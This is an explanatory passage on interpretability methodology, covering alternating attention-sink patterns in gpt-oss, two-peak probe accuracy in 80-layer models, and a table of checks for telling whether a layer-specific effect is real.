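Some irregularities come from the model's layout. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the share of attention heads that use the first token as a sink rises and falls from one layer to the next. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models alternate between attention blocks that can attend to the whole text and blocks that can attend only to nearby tokens. In a long text, the first token is usually out of range for the second kind. A ten-layer window would hide this pattern because it contains five blocks of each kind.

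### Two peaks in 80-layer models

An informal probing experiment found a different irregularity in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The experimenter gave the model short texts and trained simple classifiers and regressions to predict abstract properties from each layer's outputs. Some properties were relations between two items, such as whether a given animal would eat a given food. Others concerned four-item analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

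The probes did best at about layers 12 to 16, got worse after that, and did well again at about layers 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-72B, another 80-layer model, had the same two peaks. The 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B had only one, at about layers 8 to 12 for relations and 10 to 15 for analogies. But size alone doesn't explain the second peak, because DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, also lacked it.

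All of this evidence is correlational, so the model may not use the information that a probe finds. The dip between the peaks is also ambiguous, because the blocks there may add other information to the residual stream while the analogy stays in it, or they may represent the analogy in a form that a simple probe can't read.

The dip coincided with a rise in how well probes could recover items from before about 100 words of filler text, which favours the first possibility, since these layers may be adding information from further back. Both peaks lie in the first half of the network, which distinguishes them from the change near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers could run a causal test by ablating blocks in both peaks and in the dip, then measuring how far the model's preference for the correct end of an analogy falls. If ablating the dip reduced this preference as much as ablating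 the peaks, the two-peak pattern would reflect what the probes can read rather than how much the model depends on each layer.

### How to test whether a bump is real

Several checks can show whether an irregularity belongs to a particular layer, a particular experiment or chance:

| Check | Result if the layer itself matters | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one layer at a time | The same layer stands out | The effect comes from another layer in the window |
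| Use new prompts for the same task | The bump stays at that layer | The bump disappears or moves |
| Compute an interval for the difference from nearby layers | The interval excludes zero | The interval includes zero |
| Train the same model from other random seeds | The bump appears at a similar depth | The bump is peculiar to one copy |
| Replace zeros with averages or resampled outputs | The bump keeps most of its size | The bump shrinks, so much of it came from the replacement |
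| Hold later blocks at their ordinary outputs | The bump remains | Later blocks' responses caused it |

Restoring one layer at a time is the simplest check, but single MLP and attention blocks in GPT-2 XL have effects close to zero, so a real bump may not show up. A compromise is to narrow the window in steps, for example from ten layers to five, then three. If the bump depends on one layer, it should become narrower but still include that layer.

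New prompts are essential if someone first noticed the bump in a finished plot, because people tend to notice the most extreme of many values. With 1,000 facts, a researcher could use half to choose the layer and the other half to measure its effect. Extra noise samples for the same facts would not replace new prompts, because they don't reduce the variation between facts.

The confidence interval should be for the difference between layers. Suppose the average effect is 6 points at layer 30 and 5 points at layer 29, each with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% intervals are about 5 to 7 and 4 to 6, so they overlap. But if facts with a large effect at one layer usually have a large effect at the other, the difference of 1 point might have a standard error of 0.2. Its 95% interval would then be about 0.6 to 1.4, which excludes zero.

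A bump that appears with only one random seed may be a real feature of that trained model, but it can't be a general property of the architecture. If the model was trained with only one seed, the closest substitute is a comparison with other sizes from the same family. Meng and colleagues also found strong MLP effects at the subject's last token in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, but the peaks were at different layers, so a bump at layer 30 of a 48-layer model might correspond to one near layer 15 of a 24-layer model.

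Freezing later blocks is most useful when removing a block lowers the loss, as with block 20 in Gemma-4. A researcher could zero block 20's output at image tokens while keeping block 21's output at those tokens the same as when block 20 is intact. If the loss no longer fell, the improvement would have come from how block 21 responded to the removal.
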